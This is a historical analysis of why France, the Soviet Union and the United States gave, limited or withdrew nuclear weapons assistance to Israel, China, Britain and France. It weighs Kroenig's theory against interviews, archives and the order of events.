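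The memories of Goldschmidt and André Finkelstein, who worked under him, support the idea that France and Israel had a common enemy. Finkelstein told Cohen in *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993) that French leaders probably wanted to help Israel survive. He added that France was still fighting in Algeria and that feeling against the Arab world was very strong. Kroenig goes further and argues that the French saw an Israeli bomb as a constraint on Nasser's regional ambitions. Wellerstein finds that the record appears to support this. It is a sensible inference, but neither Goldschmidt nor Finkelstein remembered a minister making that argument. They describe a shared hostility to Egypt and its allies more than a plan to constrain Egypt.

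Resentment of the superpowers explains France's own bomb better than its help to Israel. Pierre Mendès France, prime minister in 1954, returned from Washington and compared it to a meeting of gangsters, where a man without a gun is nobody. Suez must have strengthened that feeling. But Finkelstein saw no strong connection between the French and Israeli decisions. Cohen asked Goldschmidt whether Mollet had applied the same reasoning to Israel, and Goldschmidt said he had no idea.

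Unlike the strategic suppliers that charged little or nothing, France charged Israel a lot for its help. Money was certainly a motive for some of the people involved. Finkelstein said that Guillaumat favoured the deal "just to make money" and that Mollet wanted a very high price for the reactor. Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment, and the commission collected a large cash bonus for its know-how. President Eisenhower later put the cost of the project at between $100 million and $200 million.

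Good Authority contrasts Kroenig's statistics with a newspaper's suggestion that France acted because of "substantial commercial ties", but the interviews suggest that commerce was part of the explanation. The French commission wanted to export to almost anyone, partly for prestige, since Canada had just won attention by giving India a reactor. In the 1970s France agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan and a research reactor to Iraq, Israel's enemy. This interest in exports helps explain why French officials were willing to sell, but not why ministers took such a risk for Israel. The company building the reactor was so afraid of an Arab boycott that it insisted on working under another name.

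The other explanations are weaker. General Lavau, the army's representative on the commission's governing committee, argued that Jewish physicists in America must be passing secrets to Israel, and that France would therefore get them too. Finkelstein called this stupid. Goldschmidt said France received nothing important from Israel in atomic energy except money.

Guilt is a better-supported explanation. Mollet reportedly felt that he owed Israel something after it had to withdraw from Egyptian territory, and Goldschmidt had heard that Mollet, near the end of his life, counted saving Israel among his greatest achievements. But the French agreed to sell the first reactor in September 1956, before the withdrawal and the humiliation of Suez. Guilt or humiliation could therefore explain the larger reactor and the plutonium plant, but not the initial decision to help.

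Personal ties mattered most when the French state was divided. François de Rose, the diplomat in charge of atomic affairs, called the deal madness and asked what the Americans would say, but his minister, Christian Pineau, favoured it, so the objection had no effect. After his government fell, the prime minister backdated his signature, which he probably would not have done for a stranger. The war in Algeria and the quarrel with Nasser gave the chaotic French government a reason to consider the agreement, and friendship seems to have got it approved faster and on better terms.

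### Trying to stop halfway

Soon after returning to power in June 1958, Charles de Gaulle discovered another secret agreement, made in 1957 with Italy and West Germany, to cooperate on armaments, including nuclear ones. According to Finkelstein, the French hoped their partners would help pay for a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. De Gaulle cancelled the agreement on 17 June 1958, but French work for Israel continued for another two years. Goldschmidt guessed that Jacques Soustelle, the pro-Israeli minister responsible for atomic energy, had not told de Gaulle about that work.

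In 1960 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, persuaded de Gaulle to stop the plutonium plant. De Gaulle met Ben-Gurion that June. France would finish the reactor but end its work on the plant and stop supplying materials for it.

The head of the French company doing the work told Finkelstein that Paris had ordered it to dismiss its staff. The company did so, and on the same day the Israelis set up another company and hired the same people. Saint-Gobain also continued its contracts after the state withdrew. Cohen, drawing on a biography of Peres, suggested to Finkelstein and Goldschmidt that there had been an understanding that official help would end but a firm with signed contracts and money at stake could finish its job. Goldschmidt believed that equipment deliveries had stopped and couldn't say how the work continued. Finkelstein thought de Gaulle probably knew that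 it would continue.

This was partly because controls were weak, as France had no committee to review nuclear exports until the mid-1970s. But de Gaulle's own aims also made a partial stop attractive. *Franco-Israeli relations, 1958-1967* (Heimann 2016) describes him as determined to restore French influence in the Arab world, and Finkelstein thought he wanted to placate Arab governments so that he could make peace in Algeria. Dimona was still secret in June 1960, so the order couldn't have pleased those governments at the time. Presumably it was meant to limit the damage when they found out.

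The two cancellations differ mainly in how far the work had gone. The agreement with Italy and West Germany existed only on paper, whereas the Dimona site was under construction and the Israelis had plans, trained staff and French contractors. De Gaulle could withhold future deliveries, but he couldn't take back what French engineers had taught. Uranium was France's best remaining leverage. Around 1964 the French learned that Israel had been trying to buy uranium elsewhere without telling them, and they ended all uranium dealings with Israel and kept 20 tons that belonged to it. Even so, by Kroenig's account, Israel probably had its first weapon by 1967.

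### American pressure

Oneindia's account of the biography attributes the end of the weapons pact to enormous American pressure. That is doubtful as an explanation for de Gaulle's first decision, because the American embassy in Tel Aviv probably learned of the reactor in late July 1960, a month after he had met Ben-Gurion. American officials had received hints since 1958 but hadn't followed them up. When they asked in Paris that autumn, a French official denied any collaboration on a power reactor. Couve de Murville admitted the truth to the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, on 16 December. American pressure may have contributed to the formal end of the cooperation agreements, which The Jerusalem Post dates to 1961.

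Eisenhower's officials were angry in private but cautious in public. With only weeks left in office, they mainly asked questions and urged Israel to accept inspection. Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if the United States had discovered it a year or two earlier and pressed France and Norway.

President Kennedy pushed harder, but mostly against Israel. American scientists began visiting Dimona in May 1961, and in 1963 Kennedy fought what Haaretz calls a "battle of letters" to make the visits regular, warning that American support for Israel could be at risk. Sigal doubts that this amounted to the fierce opposition Kroenig describes, because the Americans settled for occasional one-day visits under tight Israeli control, which missed the underground reprocessing plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) published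 an American report from December 1960 that correctly said Dimona would include such a plant, but all known later American reports left the question open until the late 1960s. President Nixon then accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal, which CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* interprets as a concession to keep an important partner.

### What France gained and lost

France earned cash and contracts, and Saint-Gobain gained some experience from building a second plutonium plant. The strategic gain came too late to be much use. Algeria became independent in 1962, some years before Israel had a bomb, so the weapon did not help France in the war that had partly motivated the transfer. It may not have restrained Nasser either. Sigal writes that Nasser provoked the 1967 war partly to destroy Dimona before Israel had a weapon.

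France also lost control of what it had supplied. Couve de Murville had told Herter that any plutonium from the reactor would go to France, but Israel ended up with its own means of extracting it. France could not easily disown its role either. Around 1962 a senior diplomat, Charles Lucet, asked Goldschmidt whether France could deny involvement if Israel got a bomb, and Goldschmidt told him it could not.

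The common enemy is the best supported of Kroenig's three conditions. It fits both why France began helping and why it stopped, since de Gaulle turned against the project as he sought peace in Algeria and better relations with Arab states. The condition about power over the recipient also fits, because France was unlikely to fight a war on Israeli soil and so gave up little freedom of action by helping. But neither Goldschmidt nor Finkelstein mentioned this as a reason, and French officials may never have thought of it.

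The case hardly tests whether superpower pressure deters suppliers. France kept its help secret, so the United States had little chance to apply pressure until France had made most of the important decisions. De Rose's question about the Americans shows that French officials knew the United States would object. Norway and Britain, which relied on American protection, were also discreet about the heavy water. Dependence on a superpower may therefore lead some suppliers to hide their help instead of refusing it. If so, the statistics would make such pressure look more effective than it is.

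## The Soviet Union helps China, then stops

Soviet leaders helped China towards a nuclear bomb in the late 1950s. Unlike France, which could not have invaded Israel, the Soviet Union could have sent its army into China across their long shared border. Kroenig's theory implies that a state able to invade the recipient should refuse to help, especially if it is a superpower. Soviet leaders changed their minds within two years of promising China a model weapon, and China finished the bomb without them.

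### From a reactor to a bomb

Moscow first offered China protection rather than technology. In early 1950 Stalin showed the visiting Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet atomic test and indicated that Soviet weapons could defend China too. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) argues from Chinese and Russian archives that the visit strengthened Mao's resolve to build a Chinese bomb. Mao asked for help when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, came to Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev replied that China already had Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy, but he offered a small research reactor.

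In January 1955 the two governments agreed to prospect jointly for uranium in China, and in April the Soviet Union promised China a reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. From 1956 China paid a fifth of the costs of a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where several leading Chinese physicists worked. These projects were civilian, but Mao meant them to serve the weapons programme he had approved in January 1955.

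In 1954, Soviet planners calculated that the reactor they had in mind could make at most five grams of plutonium a day (Ichikawa 2019, *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*). At that rate, China would have needed more than four years to make the 8 kilograms for a basic bomb with the reactor alone.

In August 1956 the Soviet Union went further and agreed to help China build a whole atomic industry. Shen and Xia date weapons-related help to 1957, but Chinese officials' letters from that summer imply that the 1956 agreement already covered the production of enriched uranium and plutonium. If so, the Soviet Union agreed to sensitive nuclear assistance a year earlier than Shen and Xia suggest.

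The two governments signed their most important accord on 15 October 1957. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant processes. It also promised sample missiles and help in designing a test site. The Soviet negotiator, Mikhail Pervukhin, told the Chinese that his country had never offered such an agreement.

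Counts of the Soviet specialists vary, probably because they cover different groups. Shen and Xia report that 233 experts helped design and build nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. Russian sources put the number in the nuclear programme at 640, and a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry alone. About 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design.

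In the summer of 1958 a few Soviet bomb designers, including Evgeny Negin, came to China to lecture on how to build and detonate a nuclear weapon. Their leaders had rejected a proposal to share a newer design and ordered them to describe only the Soviet design of 1951. Moscow also limited its missile help. The R-2 missiles it sent had already left Soviet service, and a general who went to train Chinese crews could discuss only equipment that China already had. Some advisers never learned what was secret, so to be safe they told the Chinese only what had been in the newspapers. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese effort, concluded that Moscow meant to stay well ahead.

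### Why Moscow agreed

The United States was an enemy of both countries, and competition with it influenced Soviet nuclear planners early on. In April 1954, six months before Mao's request, the physicist Igor Kurchatov and the minister in charge of the Soviet bomb programme wrote to urge their government to supply China with a reactor. They argued that the Americans were drawing West European scientists into American nuclear work and that the Soviet Union should do the same with its allies. A second letter added Poland and Czechoslovakia to the proposal and noted that all three countries had uranium. This reasoning is closer to Colgan and Miller's competition between hierarchies than to Kroenig's idea of using an ally's arsenal to constrain an enemy.

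Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's position at home. In 1954 he was still fighting to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao's support. In June 1957 he defeated a group of senior colleagues who had tried to remove him, and on 5 July he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's view. Mao backed him. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told Nie that Moscow would help with modern weapons. The year before, China had asked for missile help and received little more than an offer to train 50 students.

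Shen and Xia infer Khrushchev's motive from the sequence of events, which is suggestive, rather than from anything he said at the time. Ichikawa dates a secret agreement on the bomb model to May 1957, before the attempt to remove Khrushchev. That date would rule out gratitude as the reason, but the archival record of the negotiations strongly supports October. Domestic politics also explains the help with the bomb better than the help with the reactor, because Moscow offered reactors to several East European countries at the same time, and Khrushchev is unlikely to have needed the support of all their leaders to stay in power.

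As leader of the alliance, Moscow risked a breach if it flatly refused to help China get nuclear weapons. China was its most important ally and had helped it through the Polish and Hungarian crises of 1956. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China also publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pursuing its own bomb. Moscow therefore had to help with the bomb to keep China's support for disarmament.

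### Why Moscow stopped

Mao's remarks about nuclear war are a popular explanation for the Soviet change of mind. In 1955 his ambassador told a Soviet official that China could withstand 100 million casualties or more, according to the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. At a conference in Moscow in November 1957, Mao said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev was shocked but kept helping, and in April 1958 he assured the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the bomb model would come soon. The remarks probably worried him more once China's actions began to match them.

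In August 1958, China shelled Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan. Mao had not consulted Moscow, which then felt obliged to promise publicly that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect China. During the fighting, an American-made Sidewinder missile fell on Chinese territory without exploding. Soviet officers asked to examine it, but the Chinese first ignored the request and then refused. When the Chinese handed it over months later, the heat-seeking sensor was missing.

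Shen and Xia see the shelling as the turning point. Roland Timerbaev, a Russian writer on the programme, says Khrushchev feared China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. But the change took several months. On 29 September, in the middle of the crisis, the two governments signed another agreement that set 1959 or 1960 as the date for finishing the nuclear projects, and in October Moscow again promised the model.

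Soviet officials then stalled. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, judged it insecure, and approved it only after the Chinese improved it. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership finally wrote to Beijing that it would not send the model for now. Its stated reason was that the United States and Britain might abandon the test-ban talks in Geneva if they learned of the transfer. It proposed to revisit the decision in about two years. It argued that China would not need the design until it could make its own bomb material, and that Soviet weapons would protect China in the meantime.

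The test-ban talks were a real concern, but they do not fully explain the timing of the refusal. Khrushchev had also wanted a test ban in April 1958, when he promised quick delivery. In private he made further nuclear help depend on relations with China, and if they did not improve, he wanted China to master the technology "the later the better". The talks gave him another reason to refuse, which was more polite to put in writing.

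The historian Viktor Gobarev argues that Khrushchev also came to fear that Mao might one day turn nuclear weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia think newer sources call for a different interpretation. In February 1959 Moscow agreed to sell China five types of warship and two types of missile, with licences to make much of the equipment. A government that expected a Chinese attack is very unlikely to have agreed to this, though it could still have wanted to keep China from getting the bomb.

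Relations worsened after Soviet and Chinese leaders quarrelled openly in October 1959. Moscow slowed its deliveries and forbade its specialists to pass on key data. In the summer of 1960 it called them home, and by 23 August all those working in the nuclear industry had left. They took important blueprints with them, although a few left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

### A strong state that did not refuse

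In Kroenig's account, Soviet leaders accepted some loss of freedom to act for the sake of the alliance against the United States, but later decided that a nuclear-armed China would harm Soviet interests in Asia.

This is plausible, but the theory has no rule for weighing the two conditions against each other. Moscow's power over China counted against helping and the common enemy counted in favour, so the theory can explain either outcome afterwards. The conditions also do not explain the reversal well. Soviet troops could reach China as easily in 1957 as in 1959, and both countries still had the United States as an enemy, even if Khrushchev had begun to negotiate with it. The larger changes were that he trusted Mao less and needed him less.

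The order of events also fits Kroenig's account poorly. In Sigal's summary, Kroenig says that the help came only after Beijing had accused Moscow of failing to support it in the 1958 crisis. But Moscow promised a bomb model ten months before the crisis, and Negin's group left China three weeks before the shelling began. The September 1958 agreement is the only major step that fits Kroenig's order. Kroenig's claim that the help was grudging is better supported, since China got an old bomb design and retired missiles.

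Kroenig's list of what strong states lose fits this case better because it includes being drawn into regional crises, which is close to what Timerbaev thinks Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev seems to have learned from the Taiwan crisis that he had underestimated this risk when he made his promise.

Soviet leaders repeatedly offered China protection as a substitute for its own nuclear weapons. Stalin did so in 1950, Khrushchev in 1954, and the Soviet government in 1958 and 1959. Under that protection, Moscow would have made every decision about using the weapons. Mao wanted to make those decisions himself, and in 1956 he told colleagues that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. An ally with that aim is unlikely to accept even a generous offer of protection in place of a weapon.

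### How far China finished alone

The withdrawal did serious damage. The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects, and by September 1960 only nine were complete. Nine others shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the technology.

How much a project suffered depended largely on how far it had got. According to the official Chinese history that Ichikawa quotes, the main part of the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete when Soviet help ended. The reactor for making plutonium was little more than a hole with a concrete base, and nobody had yet decided whether to build the reprocessing plant. China prioritized enriched uranium and used it in its first bomb. De Gaulle's two cancellations in France followed a similar pattern.

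The Lanzhou plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly faster. The historians Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng found that even there, the Soviet Union had not passed on its advanced technology for the plant or the barrier. The Chinese also had to work out for themselves how to make reactor fuel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Chinese weapon designers began exploring the science of the bomb only in early 1960.

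Chinese leaders responded by narrowing the programme and moving people and facilities into it. In July 1961 they ordered other departments to hand over 86 senior technical staff, a coal-mining team, two technical schools and several factories. Zhou had also told officials in July 1960 to buy essential technical material from Western countries and to get what they could not buy "through other means".

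China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet refusal. Zhou's plan of 1959 had allowed eight years to build up a stock of bombs. At the time of the Soviet letter of June 1959, Soviet experts in China thought the country needed at least two more years to make bomb material, even with their help. By this rough estimate, the earliest possible test would have been in mid-1961, so the cut-off delayed China by three years and a few months at most. Allowing a year to make the weapon, plus some ordinary slippage, would reduce that to two years or less. Some of the delay was probably also due to the famine and economic collapse of those years rather than to the loss of Soviet help.

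Estimates of how much time the help saved vary more. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed it saved at least 15 years, which would mean China could not have tested a bomb alone before about 1979. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and even calls the aid a hindrance in the longer term, because Moscow failed to deliver some of what it had promised and was vague about the rest.

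Both positions seem too strong. China had able scientists who had trained in the West. The physicist Qian Sanqiang had spent more than a decade in France with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the rocket specialist Qian Xuesen had trained in California. With scientists like these, China would probably not have needed until 1979 to build a bomb. But they would have had to build an enrichment plant from nothing, under a Western embargo and with little industry to draw on. Shen and Xia make a more modest and better supported claim, that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. Soviet help probably saved China several years, some of which it lost when the help stopped.

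The refusal also ended Moscow's influence over the programme. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called it a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left the Soviet Union without leverage. Mao told his colleagues in July 1960 that if Khrushchev had handed over the advanced technology, China would have found the debt hard to repay. According to Kroenig, Soviet leaders were considering an attack on the arsenal they had helped to create by the late 1960s.

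## The United States shares with Britain, cuts it off and shares again

The United States also promised an ally nuclear help and then withdrew it, but unlike the Soviet Union, it later resumed sharing. Britain shared in American atomic work during the Second World War, lost access in 1946 and regained it in 1958. By then Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. A simple explanation is that Washington shared again because Britain had shown it could build these weapons alone, so refusing help no longer kept it from having them.

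### A secret promise

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans and had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. By early 1943 the American project had outgrown theirs, and its managers stopped sharing most of its results with Britain. Winston Churchill pressed President Franklin Roosevelt to restart the exchange, and they settled the terms in Quebec that August. This wartime help ended too early to appear in Kroenig's data.

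In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it. American officials suspected that Britain wanted the research for its own industry, so Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

Under the agreement, researchers working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but the two countries would share knowledge of how to design, build and run large plants only under special arrangements approved by a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. Britain could therefore finish the war understanding bomb physics well but knowing much less about how to make plutonium in quantity.

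Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, named after the British code word for atomic work, they agreed to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat until both chose to end it. Very few people knew of the agreement. The American copy was filed among naval papers, and after Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had to ask the British for a copy.

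### Congress ends the exchange

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant, as the State Department official Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now owed the results. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

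The Quebec text partly supports Truman, since it too promised full exchange only for research and development, but the 1944 deal supports Attlee. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be vulnerable in a war, and that a new agreement, which they would have to register with the United Nations, might disrupt the talks there on international control of atomic energy.

Congress ended nuclear sharing with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It is often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. His original bill was fairly open about sharing information, but it became much stricter after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which led to the arrest of the British physicist Alan Nunn May.

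McMahon's committee wrote the law without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament, Churchill showed McMahon the agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. Churchill told the House of Commons that the senator had responded, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). Attlee answered that it had been the job of Truman's administration, not his, to inform the senators.

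McMahon publicly confirmed that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. But other senators' reactions make it doubtful that disclosure would have saved the exchange. In November 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who by then knew of the agreement, met Robert Lovett of the State Department. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that they discussed removing Britain's veto over American use of the bomb and obtaining most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium. Vandenberg said that if this failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term economic aid to Britain. If senators had known of the promise in 1946, they might have made an exception for Britain, but they might equally have tried to cancel the promise.

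Uranium gave Britain some leverage. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, so Britain had far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under a new deal in January 1948, Britain gave up its veto, the United States got most of the ore, and the two could share information in nine agreed areas as far as each country's laws allowed. Arneson conceded that the United States was more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked. When Truman said in November 1950 that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration, Attlee hurried to Washington, but Britain could no longer veto it.

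Talks about wider cooperation began in 1949 but collapsed early in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Espionage better explains why the break lasted than why it began, since Arneson lists several American objections from 1946 but does not mention spying among them.

Britain built a bomb despite the cut-off. Attlee's government secretly decided to do so in January 1947, and Britain tested one off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

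### From the first British test to the 1958 agreement

Full exchange resumed five years and nine months after the British test, which suggests that proof of ability was not enough. McMahon had said that a British success might lead Congress to rethink the matter, but he died before the test. University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* describes a history of wartime cooperation that Churchill hoped would persuade Congress to relax the law, which he believed it had passed out of ignorance. Congress loosened the restrictions a little in 1954 but kept the ban on sharing weapon designs.

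President Eisenhower's officials moved faster than Congress. In February 1957 Eisenhower authorised an exchange of information on military reactors. According to a document held by ICAAD, American observers were to travel under cover to watch Britain's Pacific tests that May. So cooperation was growing before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957.

Three weeks after the Sputnik launch, Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met in Washington. In their joint declaration, printed in Hansard (1957), they said that the countries of the free world depended on one another and that Eisenhower would ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. The New York Times, quoted in a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, wrote that the administration expected a "stiff battle" and had decided to fight it with Sputnik's "indirect assistance".

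When Eisenhower made his promise, Britain had not yet proved that it could make a hydrogen bomb. Its hydrogen designs had produced much smaller explosions than planned in May and June 1957, and its first full success came on 8 November, two weeks after the promise but before Congress voted. The amendment became law on 2 July 1958, according to US Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958), and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement allowed them to exchange weapon designs and allowed Britain to buy an American submarine reactor.

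The new law allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The congressional committee explained that a few tests would not be enough and that the ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons in its own plants. Only Britain qualified. Military agreements also had to wait 60 days, during which the two houses of Congress could veto them, as Ramey notes in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

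### Why Washington changed its mind

The "substantial progress" rule is the best evidence that Britain's own success mattered, because Congress made that success a legal requirement for sharing. Kroenig's reasoning about strong states also supports this conclusion. By 1958 the United States had already lost most of the freedom of action that a British bomb could take away, so helping Britain improve its arsenal would restrict the United States much less than helping it build a first bomb.

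But the rule also excluded other allies, and that may have been its main purpose. It is better evidence of which allies Congress was willing to help than of why it wanted to help any of them.

The Soviet threat explains the timing better, but the American law stayed in force after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Sputnik probably did more to change minds in Congress than in the White House. A week after the launch, Eisenhower wrote in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan* that he had long advocated closer ties, and his earlier steps on reactors support that claim.

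There is also a practical case for burden sharing. Early in 1958 the two governments were completing an agreement to station American intermediate-range missiles in Britain, as Macmillan wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*. These missiles could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America, whose long-range missiles were not yet ready. The United States got launch sites it needed at about the time it gave Britain what Britain wanted. But no document cited here makes one a condition of the other, and allies use language like the declaration's about shared tasks whatever their motives. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told Eisenhower before the meeting that British and American purposes differed somewhat, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

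There is less evidence for 1958 that Washington wanted influence over British forces. The National Security Archive reports that American officials believed, correctly, that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union if Washington did not come to its aid. Such a strike could pull the United States into a nuclear war, which was a good reason to want some say over British forces. Influence could also run the other way, and Dean Rusk, secretary of state from 1961, worried that Britain tended to "move in on our independence".

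On balance, Britain's success removed the main reason for refusing, and Sputnik made it possible to change the law, as Eisenhower already wanted. Refusal could no longer prevent a British bomb, but it still made British weapons slower and more expensive to develop. In *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, in August 1958, Macmillan welcomed an American promise to be as generous "as the law will permit" and reminded Eisenhower of twelve years of "immense efforts". Britain soon adopted an American hydrogen bomb design, which it would probably not have done if its own work had been as good.

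The claim also doesn't apply to 1943. Roosevelt agreed to share with Britain before anybody had a bomb, because both countries feared that Germany might get one first.

### Polaris

Britain then gave up part of its independence by abandoning Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, in 1960. Eisenhower had said he was willing to sell Britain Skybolt, an American missile designed to be launched from bombers, without the warheads (Macmillan, in *Memorandum From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). President Kennedy's administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962 after failed tests and rising costs, and Macmillan had no replacement.

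When the two leaders met at Nassau in the Bahamas that December, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which submarines fire from underwater. Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself and assign the force to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

Nassau counts against the idea that Washington shares only when refusal is pointless. Refusal in 1962 would have hurt Britain badly, because its bombers were becoming vulnerable and developing its own missile would have taken years. Some State Department officials would have been glad to see the British force decline. Kennedy sold the missiles anyway, largely because abandoning Macmillan after cancelling Skybolt could have brought down a friendly government and damaged the alliance.

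The sale began Britain's dependence on the United States, which continues with Trident, a missile Britain later bought on similar terms. An American president could not stop a British prime minister from firing the missiles, but the force would have slowly decayed without American support. Britain had earned that support by showing that it could manage alone, but once it had American help it had less reason to keep that ability.

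### Secret help for France

France also proved it could build nuclear weapons, but it waited longer for American help. Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with the French, but the law was an obstacle and Dulles was reluctant. Kennedy still refused to help after France's first nuclear test in February 1960. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes his warning to Macmillan that aiding France would make the Germans much more likely to want nuclear weapons eventually. The Johnson administration made the refusal formal policy in 1964, and Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military structure in 1966.

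De Gaulle resigned in 1969, the year Richard Nixon became president. That December the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Nixon met President Georges Pompidou in February 1970 and decided "to be forthcoming". In 1971 his administration approved help with nuclear safety, computer exports and the reliability of existing French missiles, but not with new missiles. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* shows that officials were divided. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, opposed sharing a navigation system that would have made the missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons. Gerard Smith, the arms control director, asked the White House not to help at all.

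France wanted more help, and in 1973 its defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger of a nuclear warhead. The law barred American officials from handing over weapon designs, but under this arrangement the French would describe their plans and the Americans would tell them if they were going wrong. This could save a competent team many failed experiments, but it would be of little use to a country without its own designers, which would have no designs for the Americans to assess.

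It's unclear when this guidance began. In 1975 a White House aide told the French that the law was an obstacle even to indirect help. Former officials told Richard Ullman, the political scientist who revealed the programme in 1989, that the guidance did take place and that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

The motives are better documented than in the British case. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a stronger French force would help against the Soviet Union. Kissinger also wanted to influence French policy and keep the European Community from uniting against the United States. He planned to tempt the French with "tid-bits" and let them hope they might get ahead of the British, while only keeping them level with the British.

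Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, argues in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Washington took a stake in the French programme because it couldn't stop it. He adds that, as far as is publicly known, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything similar that France could not have developed alone. This is much like the claim about Britain, and it is partly right. But Washington refused to help in 1964, when it couldn't have stopped the programme either. French officials said the help they later received saved them "time and money", so it did change what France could afford.

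France's ability made American help possible, but the help came only because leaders changed between 1964 and 1970. The new French president wanted better relations, and Nixon worried less than his predecessors about the spread of nuclear weapons.

Other capable states have received less help. There is no known American programme to improve Israeli or Indian warheads, although both countries have the bomb and good relations with Washington. Neither is a formal ally or a party to the NPT, which treats both as non-nuclear states and so bars the United States from helping them make weapons. Tertrais thinks such help to India is out of the question, but he sees one similarity with France, in that Washington uses civilian cooperation to stay close to a programme it once opposed.

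### Allies that carry American bombs

The United States began stationing nuclear bombs at European bases in the 1950s and trained allied pilots to deliver them. NATO nuclear sharing, as this became known, gave allies without nuclear weapons a part in planning and a reason not to build their own, which mattered most for West Germany.

American custody was weaker at first than it sounded. Members of Congress who toured European bases in late 1960 found allied aircraft ready for take-off carrying American bombs, in places with only one American soldier guarding them. Kennedy then ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe, which let the United States give allies a real military role without depending entirely on guards or trust.

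Washington treated its allies differently depending on whether they already had nuclear weapons. It helped Britain and France improve their own weapons, while West Germany, Italy and others could train with weapons they didn't control. The NPT later made part of this division law by forbidding nuclear states to hand over weapons or control of them. The United States maintained that nuclear sharing complied with the treaty because it would not release the bombs unless war broke out, when the treaty would no longer apply.

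### Whether other allies could follow

Some American strategists now ask whether more allies should have their own nuclear arsenals. For the think tank CSIS, Astrid Chevreuil interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington could permit or help certain allies to acquire nuclear weapons. She counted 21 who reported a negative view in their circles, 15 who reported a mixed or increasingly favourable one, four who reported an openly positive one and two who said the subject did not come up. Experts who knew more about nuclear proliferation tended to view the idea less favourably.

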